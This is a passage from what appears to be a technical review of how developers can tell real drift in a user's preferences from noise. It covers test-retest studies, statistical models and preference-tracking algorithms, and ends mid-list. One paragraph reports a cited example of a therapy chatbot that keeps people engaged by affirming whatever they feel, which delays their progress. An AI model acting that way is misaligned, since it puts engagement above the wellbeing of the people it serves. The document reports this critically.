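*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a three-day test-retest check in which ten people compared 75 pairs of answers to their own past questions a second time, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

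The sample is small, so chance alone could have produced the gap between strong and slight preferences. The overall figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the range may be wider because all the judgments came from ten people. A person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as disagreeing, so the other 32% were not all reversals. Still, a language model had screened the candidates in the main study and kept those with substantial differences, so the paired answers were not near-identical.

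Response noise alone could produce this figure. A person who picks her preferred answer 80% of the time makes the same choice in both sessions with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The three-day figure is mainly useful as a baseline. If the same people repeated the pairs after six months and gave the same answers 60% of the time, a developer who ignored this baseline would conclude that 40% of judgments had changed. But 32 points of that disagreement would have been there within three days, and only the other eight could be a sign of drift. Even those eight points would be hard to detect with 75 pairs, since chance typically moves the agreement rate by more than five points.

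Because slight preferences were so unreliable, the researchers used only the strong ones, 291 pairs in all, to train and test their reward model. That removes a good deal of noise but makes change harder to track. A person who gradually goes from strongly preferring short answers to strongly preferring long ones passes through a period of slight preferences, and a developer who discards those will notice the change late.

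### What people write in different places

Unlike surveys and retests, usage records don't require people to answer questions. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) studied 1,667 Reddit users, using three posts per person, each from a different community. Two programs extracted features from every post, one by matching words against dictionaries and the other with a language model. GPT-4o then used each set of features to fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which gave scores on 26 scales for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk.

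Differences among the same person's posts accounted for 72% to 74% of the variation in these scores, and differences between people accounted for the rest. The researchers concluded that a user's momentary state matters two to three times as much as their stable traits.

The analysis draws on latent state-trait theory, which divides a measurement into a stable trait, a passing state and error. But Harry and colleagues estimated state and error together, so a badly scored post counts as a change in the person. The scoring seems to have been poor, since scores for the same trait in the same post had an average correlation of only 0.06 between the two programs' features.

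Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods largely agreed on the overall shape of a post's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71. However, such agreement can arise if most people score higher on some questionnaires than on others. They also argue that noise would have made the results differ from scale to scale, whereas differences between people accounted for 25% to 31% of the variation on every scale.

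In fact, noise could explain that uniformity. The average of three random scores varies a third as much as a single score. If a researcher takes the variance of such averages as the variance between people, purely random numbers give a between-person share of

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 25%

which is almost what the Reddit posts gave. Harry and colleagues themselves acknowledge that three posts per person inflate this share, and call their 26% a likely upper bound.

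In *Personas Are Not People*, two of the same researchers, Harry and Feng (2026), reanalyze the data and note that the earlier figure did not remove measurement noise. After correcting for the small number of posts, they estimate that differences between people account for about 1% of the variation in the five main personality traits. They interpret this as evidence that nearly all the variation is within each person across situations. However, the other 99% still includes scoring errors. People with perfectly stable personalities would produce the same figure if a single post revealed almost nothing about its author.

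The posts do show some effect of context. Whichever program extracted the features, posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism than posts in a general forum, and posts about personal finance scored higher on concern for security. Part of this must come from the topic, since a post about debt will mention security whoever writes it. The scores describe personality rather than preferences, and the researchers chose the posts by community rather than by date, so the scores can't show drift. Li and colleagues cite the original result as a reason to model a user's preferences as changing states, but their own survey supports that choice better than the Reddit analysis does.

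### Choices from a menu someone else picked

Companies that recommend films, songs or products have much longer records, with a date on every choice. Yehuda Koren's 2009 analysis of Netflix film ratings is an early study of such records. Li and colleagues cite it, along with later work by Rafailidis and Nanopoulos, among the recommender systems that model preference drift from dated behaviour. The average rating in the Netflix data rose suddenly in early 2004. So many people are unlikely to have become easier to please in the same few weeks. A better recommender would have raised ratings by showing people films they were more likely to enjoy, and a redesigned rating screen might also have raised them.

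The same difficulty affects the record of a single person, because a log contains only choices from menus that the system picked. Suppose Petra likes comedies and documentaries equally. In January, her streaming service fills half the menu with each, and half of what she watches is documentaries. By June, documentaries make up 80% of the menu. If she still picks without favouring either kind, they will make up 80% of her viewing too, and her taste will seem to have shifted even though only the menu changed.

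A real change in preference can also go unnoticed if we look only at what a person watches. Suppose that by June Petra has grown so fond of comedies that she is four times as likely to pick any given comedy as any given documentary, a reward difference of about 1.4 in a Bradley-Terry model. If the June menu has four documentaries for every comedy, the two effects cancel out and she watches equal numbers of each, just as she did in January.

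Usage records are even harder to interpret when the service chooses what to show a user based on her earlier clicks. If she happens to watch a few documentaries in February, the service shows her more in March, and she clicks on more of them. Her record then shows a smooth trend that looks very much like drift. Mere exposure may also have made her fonder of documentaries, in which case the trend would be partly an induced preference shift.

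If the service has stored every menu, an analyst can correct for much of this by counting how often Petra chose each kind of film relative to how often it was on offer. In June, that calculation would reveal her new taste for comedies. The correction fails if comedies have disappeared from the menu altogether. A service can keep that from happening by filling a few places on the menu at random, though it will sometimes show her films she won't like. Position also affects people's choices. Kirk and colleagues put the models in random order, and people still ranked the one on the far right best in 28.6% of trials, slightly more than the 25% expected if position had no effect.

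Even when people can choose among all the models, their behaviour can be a poor guide to their preferences. In the same experiment, every participant saw all four models at once, and the researchers recorded which one each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. The favourite suggested by these measures matched the one from people's explicit judgments only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Someone may write a lot to a model because the conversation is going well, or because the model keeps misunderstanding the question.

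### Why principles look steadier than single judgments

After 22 months, 92% of people endorsed their old principles, yet after three days people repeated only 68% of their choices between answers. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show that principles are more stable than judgments. People endorsing a principle saw their old statement and only had to accept it, whereas people repeating a choice had to reach the same answer again without seeing their first one. If they had seen their earlier choices, they might have endorsed most of those too.

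A principle also summarizes many occasions, so errors on single occasions tend to cancel out. Suppose again that a person picks the answer she likes better four times in five. If she makes nine independent choices between short and long answers, the majority will match her real preference about 98% of the time. If her preference and her carelessness stay the same, two such majorities taken months apart would agree about 96% of the time, while two single choices would agree only 68% of the time.

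Context has a similar effect. The instructions for the PRISM statements invited people to say how an AI model should behave differently in different situations, and some later edits added such rules. Someone who writes "be brief at work, but patient when I'm upset" is applying one steady principle, though her individual choices will vary with her mood.

Preferences may also differ in how stable they really are. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on how preferences change, cites Ronald Inglehart's argument that early experience shapes people's core values and that a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. It reports that making a choice changes a preference mostly when that preference was weak or uncertain. A user's wish for honest answers is likely to be long-held and firm, but a preference between two explanations of depreciation may have formed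 only when the question came up.

Principles can't replace judgments because they leave so much open. In the experiment with the four models, one form of the written description summarised a person's stated preferences and past feedback, and the model that read it averaged 59 points, compared with 65 for the model with personal vectors. Part of the gap came from its shorter answers, and a more capable model might have made better use of the description. But people don't always reward what they ask for. Words such as "honest" and "unbiased" appear in the statements, yet participants rated flattering answers higher.

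A user's stated principle can also stay the same while the preference behind it drifts, and a survey of principles would miss that drift. For example, Petra could have written "explain things clearly" in April and still endorsed it in June, although two months of bookkeeping had changed what she wanted explained.

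## Statistical models for separating lasting change from noise

To learn whether two months of bookkeeping changed Petra's preferences, a developer has to study her individual choices. Suppose she picked short answers over long ones 73% of the time in April and 60% in June. With enough choices, the developer can be confident that the drop wasn't due to chance, but more choices of the same kind won't explain why it happened.

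### A weaker preference or less attention

In the Bradley-Terry model, carelessness looks just like a weakened preference, and a habit can too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds terms for attention and habit:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (r(A) − r(B))

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. The multiplier β on the reward difference stands for the attention a person gives to the comparison, and the added term η stands for habits unrelated to the reward, such as picking whatever is on the left. Petra's log-odds were about 1 in April and 0.4 in June. She could like short answers less, so that the reward difference fell from 1 to 0.4, or she could like them as much as before but read with 40% of her former attention. A new screen layout that lowered η from 0 to −0.6 would produce the same figures.

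Xing proves that choices alone determine only the total on the right-hand side, so a larger reward model or more data of the same kind can't separate its parts. Inattention also makes each choice less informative, so at 40% attention it takes about six times as many choices to establish which of two answers Petra prefers.

If a user's attention drops equally across all comparisons, her learned rewards shrink but keep their order. Uneven attention can change the order. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the user picks the better option more often than not in every pair. But the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the differences between A and B or A and C, so she picks B over C unusually often. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices ranks B above A. A developer who compared learned rewards before and after such a shift in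 attention would see A and B switch ranks, even though the user's true rewards stayed the same.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats each answer's reward as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. Comparisons between answers can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper proposes asking about each answer separately. Two yes-or-no questions about a single answer, one with a low bar and one with a high bar, are enough to recover both values.

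Suppose the low bar ("acceptable") is at 0 and the high bar ("good") is at 1. In April, Petra calls short answers acceptable 84% of the time and good 50% of the time. On a bell curve, that puts the low bar one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar at the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. In June, the figures are 69% and 50%. The mean is still 1, but the low bar is now only half a standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation has doubled to 2. Petra has become less consistent, but she likes short answers as much as before.

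This works only if her bars haven't moved. If bookkeeping has raised her bar for a good answer, the calculation will wrongly show that she likes the answers less. Fang and colleagues didn't have this problem, because they set the bars from scores by other reward models and AI judges, and they studied disagreement among people.

Response times offer another clue, since people usually take longer over close decisions. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried far more information about the size of the difference than a single choice did. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices combined with response times can reveal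 the average preference of a group whose members differ, even when choices alone can't. The proof assumes that everyone gathers the same amount of evidence before answering. Petra may choose slowly because she likes two answers about equally, but also because the answers are long or because she was interrupted.

### Repeating a question within and between sessions

Psychologists who study gambling choices have a design made for this problem. They show a person the same pair twice in one short session, hidden among other pairs, and then again in later sessions. In the true-and-error model, which Birnbaum (2021) describes in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, the person has one true preference throughout a session but gives the wrong answer with probability e. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

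agreement within a session, A = (1 − e)² + e²

With an error rate of 0.1, agreement is 82%. Between sessions, some preferences may also have flipped. For those, the two answers agree only if exactly one of them is an error, which has probability 1 − A. If a share d of preferences has flipped, then

agreement between sessions = (1 − d)A + d(1 − A) = A − d(2A − 1)

Suppose A is 0.68, as in the three-day retest of AI answers, so the error rate is 0.2. If a fifth of the person's preferences then flip, agreement falls to 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.608. A researcher needs about 690 repeated pairs within sessions and another 690 between sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If Petra repeated one pair of each kind every day, collecting them would take almost two years, and her preferences could change again in the meantime.

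Clearer questions make drift much easier to detect. If they cut the error rate from 0.2 to 0.1, the same amount of drift would lower agreement from 82% to about 69%, and about 175 repeated pairs of each kind would be enough.

Birnbaum used the design with 24 students, who completed 30 sessions online in under two hours. Each session contained 12 pairs of gambles, shown twice with their positions swapped. In one pair, the first gamble paid $15, $15 or $3 with equal chances, and the second always paid $10. Birnbaum left out two students who answered almost at random. The other 22 reversed 13.5% of their choices within sessions and 18.1% between sessions, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Under the formula, these averages imply that about 6% of preferences differed between one session and another.

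The model also makes a testable prediction. If errors are equally likely in both directions, people should switch from the first gamble to the second within a session as often as they switch back. Three of the 22 students' answers departed significantly from the model. One of these students chose inconsistently for 21 sessions, then settled on picking X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. This cycle is consistent with always taking the gamble more likely to pay the larger prize, a rule the student may well have discovered during the experiment.

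For 21 of the 22 students, reversals also became more common as the number of sessions between two answers grew. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, explain this kind of result with a model in which how a person weighs gambles shifts a little from session to session. A person who picked a new preference at random for each answer would reverse as often between answers in the same session as between answers many sessions apart.

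The calculation depends on several assumptions about independence:

- An error on one presentation must not make an error on another more or less likely.
- The error rate must not depend on which option the person truly prefers.
- The true preference must stay the same throughout a session.
- For the formula with d, the error rate must also be the same in both sessions and for preferences that flip and those that don't.

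Memory can break the first assumption. If Petra remembers what she chose ten minutes ago and repeats it, the agreement between her answers within a session will be too high. By the following week she has forgotten, so her answers agree less, which looks like drift. Birnbaum's filler questions and swapped positions reduce this risk but don't remove it.

A change in how carelessly a user answers is just as misleading. Suppose Petra's error rate rises from 0.1 in April to 0.3 in June while her preferences stay the same. Her answers to repeated questions agree 82% of the time within April but only 66% of the time between April and June. A developer who used April as the baseline would conclude that a quarter of her preferences had flipped. Repeating questions within June would reveal the mistake, because her answers agree only 58% of the time within that month.

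The last assumption probably makes drift harder to find than the formula implies. Weak preferences are likely to flip most easily and tend to have the highest error rates, so their flips lower agreement less.

Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, simulated people whose true preferences changed within a session. The model counted those changes as errors and so overestimated the error rate, but its estimates of how often people held each set of preferences were still quite accurate. Each simulation had 10,000 sessions, far more than any real person could complete.

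Real data give some support for treating quick reversals as errors. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in PRISM where one person rated an identical exchange twice and gave clearly different scores. It attributed only one of them, about 2%, to a genuinely unstable preference. In another case, the AI had just repeated the user's prompt, and the same person scored that response both 47 and 1 out of 100. However, the researchers had to infer the causes from the exchanges and scores, and were looking for inconsistency rather than drift over months.

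Even a large change is hard to detect in one person. Schramm (2020), in *The individual true and error model*, simulated people who held a circular set of preferences about half the time. The most sensitive conventional test detected these preferences in 44% to 51% of cases with 12 sessions per person, and in 70% to 76% with 24. Schramm also notes that two options of nearly equal value can appear in the model either as a preference that keeps flipping or as a high error rate. Which one appears depends on the pattern of reversals within and between sessions, which is hard to establish from a few sessions.

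### Traits, states and error

In a true-and-error model, a preference that Petra holds only on a bad day is still a true preference. The share d therefore includes moods as well as drift. Latent state-trait theory, which the Reddit analysis drew on, deals with moods explicitly:

score = trait + state + error

The trait is what stays the same in a person across occasions, and the state is the person's departure from it on one occasion. According to *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, the state includes the effects of the situation and of how the person responds to it. If a quarrel makes Petra want patience and her neighbour want brevity, those effects would therefore count as part of each person's state. The model in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* assumes that states and errors average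 zero and that states, errors and the trait are uncorrelated with one another.

Researchers need at least two measurements on each of at least two occasions to separate trait, state and error. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* describes a simple method and applies it to a self-control test split into halves. The method uses covariance, a measure of how much two sets of scores rise and fall together across people. Errors don't contribute to covariance because they are independent, and states contribute only when both scores come from the same occasion. The covariance between occasions therefore estimates the variance of the trait, and the extra covariance within an occasion estimates the variance of the state.

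Suppose many users rate their liking for short answers with two similar questions in April and two more in June, and that the ratings for each question have a variance of 1. If the covariance between questions is 0.7 within a month and 0.5 between months, the trait accounts for 50% of the variance, the state for 20% and error for 30%. Researchers call the trait's share consistency and the state's share occasion-specificity. Some calculate these shares after removing error from the total variance, as in *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, a study of smokers' moods. The same data would then give 71% and 29%, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

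Two occasions still can't separate a mood from drift, since either one lowers the covariance between April and June. A third occasion can, as these invented figures illustrate:

| What varies besides error | Same day | Two months apart | Eight months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Passing moods | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moods and drift | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Moods lower the covariance by the same amount over two months as over eight, because Petra's mood in April is no more like her mood in June than her mood in December. Drift accumulates, so the covariance keeps falling as the time between measurements grows. A mood that lasts for months would look like drift here, and most people might count it as drift anyway.

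The same method can be tried on the Reddit posts that Harry and colleagues analyzed, treating the two programs' scores for each post as two measurements of one occasion. Those scores barely correlated, so trait and state together would account for only about 6% of the variance. Nearly everything the researchers attributed to people's momentary states would then be error.

Harry and Feng propose a finer division, in which a situation also brings out one of a person's identities, such as parent or employee. Petra may want different answers as a treasurer than as a neighbour. To tell that kind of pattern from noise, a researcher has to observe the same person in the same situation more than once.

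All these shares describe a group, so a consistency of 50% doesn't mean that half of Petra's own variation is stable. If everyone's liking for short answers dropped by a point, the average rating would change but the covariances wouldn't.

### A preference that moves a little at a time

An assistant has to update its estimate for one person after every rating. A common statistical model for this is the random walk, in which a preference moves by a small random amount at each step and each rating adds its own noise:

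preference now = previous preference + change

rating = preference now + noise

If both the change and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate comes from a Kalman filter, a procedure that corrects its estimate after each observation:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (rating − old estimate)

The weight K depends on λ, the variance of the change divided by the variance of the noise. K settles at the value for which K² = λ(1 − K), which is about 0.10 when λ is 0.01 and about 0.27 when λ is 0.1.

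Suppose the assistant's estimate of Petra's liking for short answers is 7 out of 10, and she rates a short answer 4. The estimate falls to 6.7 with the lower ratio and 6.2 with the higher one. After five ratings of 4 in a row, it is 5.8 with the lower ratio and 4.6 with the higher one. If the assistant switches to long answers when the estimate drops below 5, it switches only with the higher ratio, so the ratio the developer assumed determines whether five low ratings count as drift.

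In principle, the ratio can come from the data. The difference between two ratings contains two lots of noise plus all the change between them, so its variance is

2 × noise variance + number of steps × change variance

With a ratio of 0.01, this is 2.01 times the noise variance for ratings one step apart and 2.5 times for ratings 50 steps apart. Distinguishing these values reliably takes hundreds of pairs of ratings at each gap, much as in the true-and-error design. Passing moods would also raise the variance over the first few steps, and a developer who looked only at short gaps could mistake that rise for drift.

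Ecologists face the same problem when they follow animals with imprecise trackers. *State-space models' dirty little secrets* tested models like this one on simulated data, where the correct answer was known. Estimates were often far off when measurement error was much larger than the true movement. Giving the model the correct size of the measurement error helped but didn't always solve the problem. This matters because large measurement error is the main reason to use such a model.

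Ratings are also difficult to model because they come in steps, such as 1 to 5, rather than on a continuous scale. *Ordinal Outcome State-Space Models for Intensive Longitudinal Data* adapts the model to such answers. Simultaneously estimating how people change and how they use the scale worked in simulations but caused trouble with real data, and the paper recommends estimating the two in separate steps.

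The random walk also assumes that preferences change gradually. If Petra becomes treasurer and her preference changes in a day, a filter with a weight of 0.10 needs about seven ratings to move halfway to the new value. A larger weight would catch up sooner but follow noise more closely the rest of the time. The forgetting rules in tracking algorithms involve the same trade-off.

### When a person wants two things at once

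Some people who seem to change their minds are in conflict with themselves. Suppose Petra likes to have music on while she does the accounts. Calm music suits the work, but she finds one singer hard to turn off. Her listening time will suggest that she prefers the singer, and she will say she prefers calm music if the music service asks her, though both preferences may be stable.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan modelled a user with inconsistent preferences as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2". *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) generalizes this model. System 2 decides whether to engage with what the service suggests, and system 1 decides for how long. The service optimizes for the longest possible engagement and learns from what users accept and refuse.

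Suppose Petra listens to ten songs in a row when she accepts the singer and four when she accepts calm music. If she accepts everything, the service gains more from suggesting the singer. It gains more from calm music only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. So to get better suggestions later, she has to turn down music she would have somewhat enjoyed. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Other users get the suggestions that suit the service.

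An analyst watching Petra do this would see her refuse the singer more and more often and might well record a drift in taste, though she has changed only how she deals with the service. Later that evening, when she has finished the accounts, she may accept the singer every time. Shirali treats the same person as a different type of user in each session, depending on that person's intent, which is a form of context dependence.

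To tell conflict from drift, a service needs a measure of each system, such as listening time together with a rating given afterwards. The two measures should eventually move in the same direction if Petra's taste is drifting, but if she is in conflict, they differ from the start and stay that way. Shirali also finds that users need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else for them, because only someone who really objects would bother.

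Shirali's results are theorems about a simple model with two kinds of content and a service that already knows how each type of user behaves. They don't show how common such conflicts are. But the same conflict can arise with an assistant. In one of Shirali's examples, a therapy chatbot keeps people talking by affirming whatever they feel, even though this delays their progress.

### What the missing information costs

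Repeating questions on purpose is the most direct way to measure noise, but it tries the user's patience and may slightly alter her preference, because choosing can change what people like. The developer should pick the repeats at random. If the assistant re-asks only when an answer surprised it, it will mostly repeat questions whose first answers contained an error, and the second answers will move back towards normal for the reason Chen and Risen gave.

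Recording the context can show that apparent drift follows a stable rule, such as "patient after a quarrel". The assistant then has to know about the quarrel, which Petra may prefer to keep to herself. Separating situations also makes the estimates noisier, because if the developer distinguishes four, each has on average only a quarter of the choices. Context doesn't help if it changed at the same time as everything else. If Petra made all her April choices as an ordinary member and all her June choices as treasurer, no analysis of those choices can separate the effect of the new role from the effect of time passing.

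Asking the user whether her preference has changed is often more efficient than inferring it from her choices. Suppose the assistant starts with a 10% estimate that she no longer wants short answers, and that people in her position report a change 80% of the time when there has been one and 10% of the time when there hasn't. If the assistant asks and she reports a change, the estimate rises to 47%. Seeing her choose one long answer raised it only to 19%. But a question interrupts her work, and people can't always report their preferences accurately, as the tasters who defended a jam they hadn't chosen showed. It is safer to ask what she wants now than why she made an earlier choice.

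A developer can also pool data across users. The 690 repeated pairs that would take Petra almost two years to produce could come from 138 people who each repeat five. In Schramm's simulations, a model that assumed some similarity among people estimated each person's preferences considerably better than separate analyses did. With 15 people and 12 sessions each, it cut the average squared error from 0.020 to 0.011. Pooling also helps reveal system changes that affect many users at once, such as a new screen layout.

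The drawback is that each person's estimate moves towards the average. If most users' preferences rarely change, the assistant will be slow to infer that Petra's have, and the fewer choices she has made, the longer it will treat her new preference as noise.

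## Algorithms that track a changing reward

An assistant can't wait for 690 repeated comparisons before it writes Petra's next answer. It has to keep a working estimate of what she wants and revise it after each reaction, without knowing whether that reaction was a slip. Computer scientists have proposed several rules for doing this and, for some of them, have proved limits on how much reward the assistant can lose while a user's preferences change.

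### Giving old choices less weight

The simplest rule is to count recent choices more heavily. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied it to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model. They start from the Bradley-Terry model with rewards that depend on time, known as the dynamic Bradley-Terry model. Because they want the rewards at the present time T, they multiply the usual loss for a comparison made at time t by

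weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the newest comparison counts in full and one from 50 steps earlier counts about 8%. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Suppose Petra compares a short answer with a long one at every step and picks the short one 73% of the time. Then her taste reverses, and she picks it 27% of the time. For a single repeated question, the discounted loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the weighted share of her past choices. After a long history, that share behaves as follows:

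| Discount γ | Typical error in the share before the reversal | Chance of wrongly favouring the long answer before the reversal | Choices needed after the reversal to favour the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 15 points | about 7% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 7 points | about 0.1% | 14 |
| 0.99 | 3 points | almost none | 69 |

As with the weight in a Kalman filter, a setting that reacts quickly also reacts to noise. The best discount depends on how much the user will change. In Son and colleagues' theorem it is

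γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where d is the number of parameters in the reward and B is a cap on how far they move in total over T steps. With 8 parameters, 100 steps and a cap of 2, the discount is 0.95. With a cap of 8 it is 0.90. The developer has to know B in advance, although the amount of drift is usually what they are trying to find out.

The guarantee also weakens when preferences change. For a fixed amount of drift, the bound on the lost reward shrinks as the inverse fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas standard methods for unchanging rewards achieve the inverse square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The theorem covers only models linear in a fixed set of features, which are much simpler than the language model in the experiments.

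That model was the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. In one experiment, Son and colleagues used one automatic scoring program to label pairs of answers up to a chosen date and a different one afterwards. Discounting helped most when the switch came late and changed many labels. Accuracy on the newest preferences was then up to 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary methods. In a second experiment, they moved the labels gradually from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. The discounted method scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. Writing the date into the prompt barely helped. Discounting did no harm when the labels didn't change.

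However, in one group of experiments the researchers calculated the discount from the time of the switch, which a developer with real users wouldn't know. The discount was 0.76 for a switch at step 81 of 100 and 0.91 for one at step 51.

### What regret theory guarantees

Son and colleagues' method learns from a fixed dataset. An assistant in use also chooses which answers Petra sees, which determines the comparisons it can learn from. Theorists study this problem as a dueling bandit. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among K options and learns only about the ones it tries. In a dueling bandit, the algorithm shows the user two options each round and learns which one they preferred.

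The regret for a round depends on how often the user's current favourite would beat the two options shown. If Petra now prefers long answers to short ones 73% of the time, the regret is 0.23 (73% minus 50%) for showing two short answers, half that for showing one of each, and zero for showing two long ones. The dynamic regret is the sum of the regret over all T rounds.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) describes an algorithm in which two copies of a learning program compete. Each copy keeps a weight for every option, usually picks an option with a high weight, and raises that weight when its pick wins. After each round it also adds a small share of the total weight to every option. Otherwise, the weight of an option that had lost for months could fall too low to recover after the user's taste changed.

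If the user's preferences stay constant within each of S stretches of time, the dynamic regret is at most about

√(S × K × T)

ignoring constants and logarithms. This requires the developer to know S beforehand. Otherwise the bound is S × √(K × T), which is three times as large for nine stretches. For gradual change, Saha and Gupta use the total variation V. In each round they take the largest change in any pair's choice probability, and V is the sum of these changes. The bound is then about

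V^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

again with V known. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general than this bound or the first one.

If S stays fixed, four times as many rounds only double the regret, so the average loss per answer halves. But if Petra's preferences change every two months indefinitely, S grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. The assistant may then lose a constant amount per answer, however long it serves her. The total variation also includes changes in carelessness, because inattentive clicking moves the choice probabilities towards 50%.

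Many changes hardly matter to an assistant, such as two disliked styles swapping ranks. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) therefore counts only significant shifts. A significant shift occurs once every option has built up a regret of at least √(K × length of the stretch) over some stretch of rounds since the last significant shift, where K is the number of options. With two styles, one that trails the other by 23 percentage points reaches this threshold after 38 rounds. Suk and Agarwal asked whether an algorithm could keep regret low whenever significant shifts are rare, without being given the number of shifts.

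They proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose there are short, medium and long answers, and a coin toss before each round decides Petra's preferences. On heads, she very slightly prefers short to medium and medium to long, yet always picks short over long. On tails, all three preferences are reversed. The medium answer is never much worse than the best one, so no significant shift ever occurs. But every comparison comes out 50–50 on average, so an algorithm can't learn from the data which answer is safe. For any algorithm, there is a case of this kind in which the regret over T rounds is at least T/8, or 125 over 1,000 rounds, where the largest possible regret is 500.

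Such preferences are peculiar, because two tiny advantages add up to a certain win. The Bradley-Terry model rules them out. It satisfies two conditions:

- An option's advantage over one further down the ranking is at least as large as its advantage over any option in between.
- That advantage is no larger than the sum of the advantages along the way.

When both hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves a regret of about √(K × (L + 1) × T), where L is the number of significant shifts, without needing to know L. They describe an earlier algorithm by Buening and Saha whose bound was √K times as large because it spent too many rounds comparing pairs of poor options.

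Even this guarantee helps little when preferences change with mood. If Petra's preference between short and long answers flipped at random each round, both styles would become intolerable roughly every 150 rounds. L would then grow in proportion to T, and the bound would again allow a constant loss per answer, so the assistant would do better to find out her mood.

### Waiting for a correction

A user can also say what was wrong with an answer. Liang and colleagues, who gave the example of the changing drink order, built a system called PAHF (Personalized Agents from Human Feedback) around such corrections. A language model checks whether each correction contains a personal preference worth storing and, if so, condenses it into a note. If a similar enough note is already stored, the system rewrites it. Otherwise, it adds the new one. Both the old and new preferences could therefore stay in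 memory if they are worded very differently.

Liang and colleagues prove that such corrections are necessary. As in the drinks example, the assistant asks only when its memory doesn't settle a request, and until it acts, the conversation looks the same whether or not the user's preference has just switched. If it learns nothing after acting, it keeps using the old preference, and its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of requests. If it updates after the first mistake following each switch, it makes at most one mistake per switch.

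The first half of the proof depends on the assistant asking only when it is in doubt. If it occasionally asked Petra whether she still wanted short answers, it could discover the switch. The second half assumes that the user corrects the mistake and that the correction reveals the right action. If Petra corrects only one mistake in five, the assistant will make five mistakes per switch on average.

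Asking the user questions first still helps when the memory leaves a request ambiguous. Each well-chosen question with m possible answers divides the chance of error by about m, so two questions with four answers each cut it to about a sixteenth of its original value. The bound on total regret is then proportional to the number of switches plus the errors that remain after these questions.

The researchers tested four versions of the assistant with simulated users. Forty of these users asked a household robot to fetch things or put them away, and 20 shopped for products. After the assistants had learned each user's preferences, the researchers swapped in a changed persona and let the assistants learn again. These are the success rates on new requests, with no feedback during the test:

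| Assistant | Household, original persona | Household, changed persona | Shopping, original persona | Shopping, changed persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the assistant that only asked questions did worse after the persona changed than the one with no memory. It had confident notes about the old persona and had largely stopped asking. Corrections fixed this, and adding questions to them barely changed the final score but reduced mistakes along the way.

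The shopping results fit the theorem less well. The questions-only assistant must have been learning from its questions, because it improved from 34.4% to 56.0% while the one with no memory stayed at about 27%. The simulated users also gave unusually good feedback. In the shopping tasks, a fixed rule named the exact feature that made a choice wrong. Petra is more likely to type another question without saying what was wrong.

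### Forgetting only what failed

Unlike a correction in words, a rating of 3 out of 10 can't identify which stored preference failed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to infer from ratings alone which part of a reward has gone out of date. Its example is a user who starts to prefer detailed answers to concise ones but cares about factual accuracy as much as before. Discounting all the old data would weaken the system's estimates of both preferences.

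PEARL uses a small neural network to predict how a user will rate each candidate answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network describes every combination of user and answer with 128 features. A matrix records how much evidence the system has about those features, and from it the system calculates an uncertainty for each candidate. In standard methods, this uncertainty only falls as ratings come in, so a system that has become confident about an old preference stops trying alternatives. PEARL can raise it again. It also keeps an error tracker for each user, which is a running average of recent prediction errors. For each request, the system takes these steps:

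1. It picks the answer with the highest value of predicted rating + 4 × tracker × uncertainty. If recent predictions have been accurate, this is nearly always the answer with the highest predicted rating.
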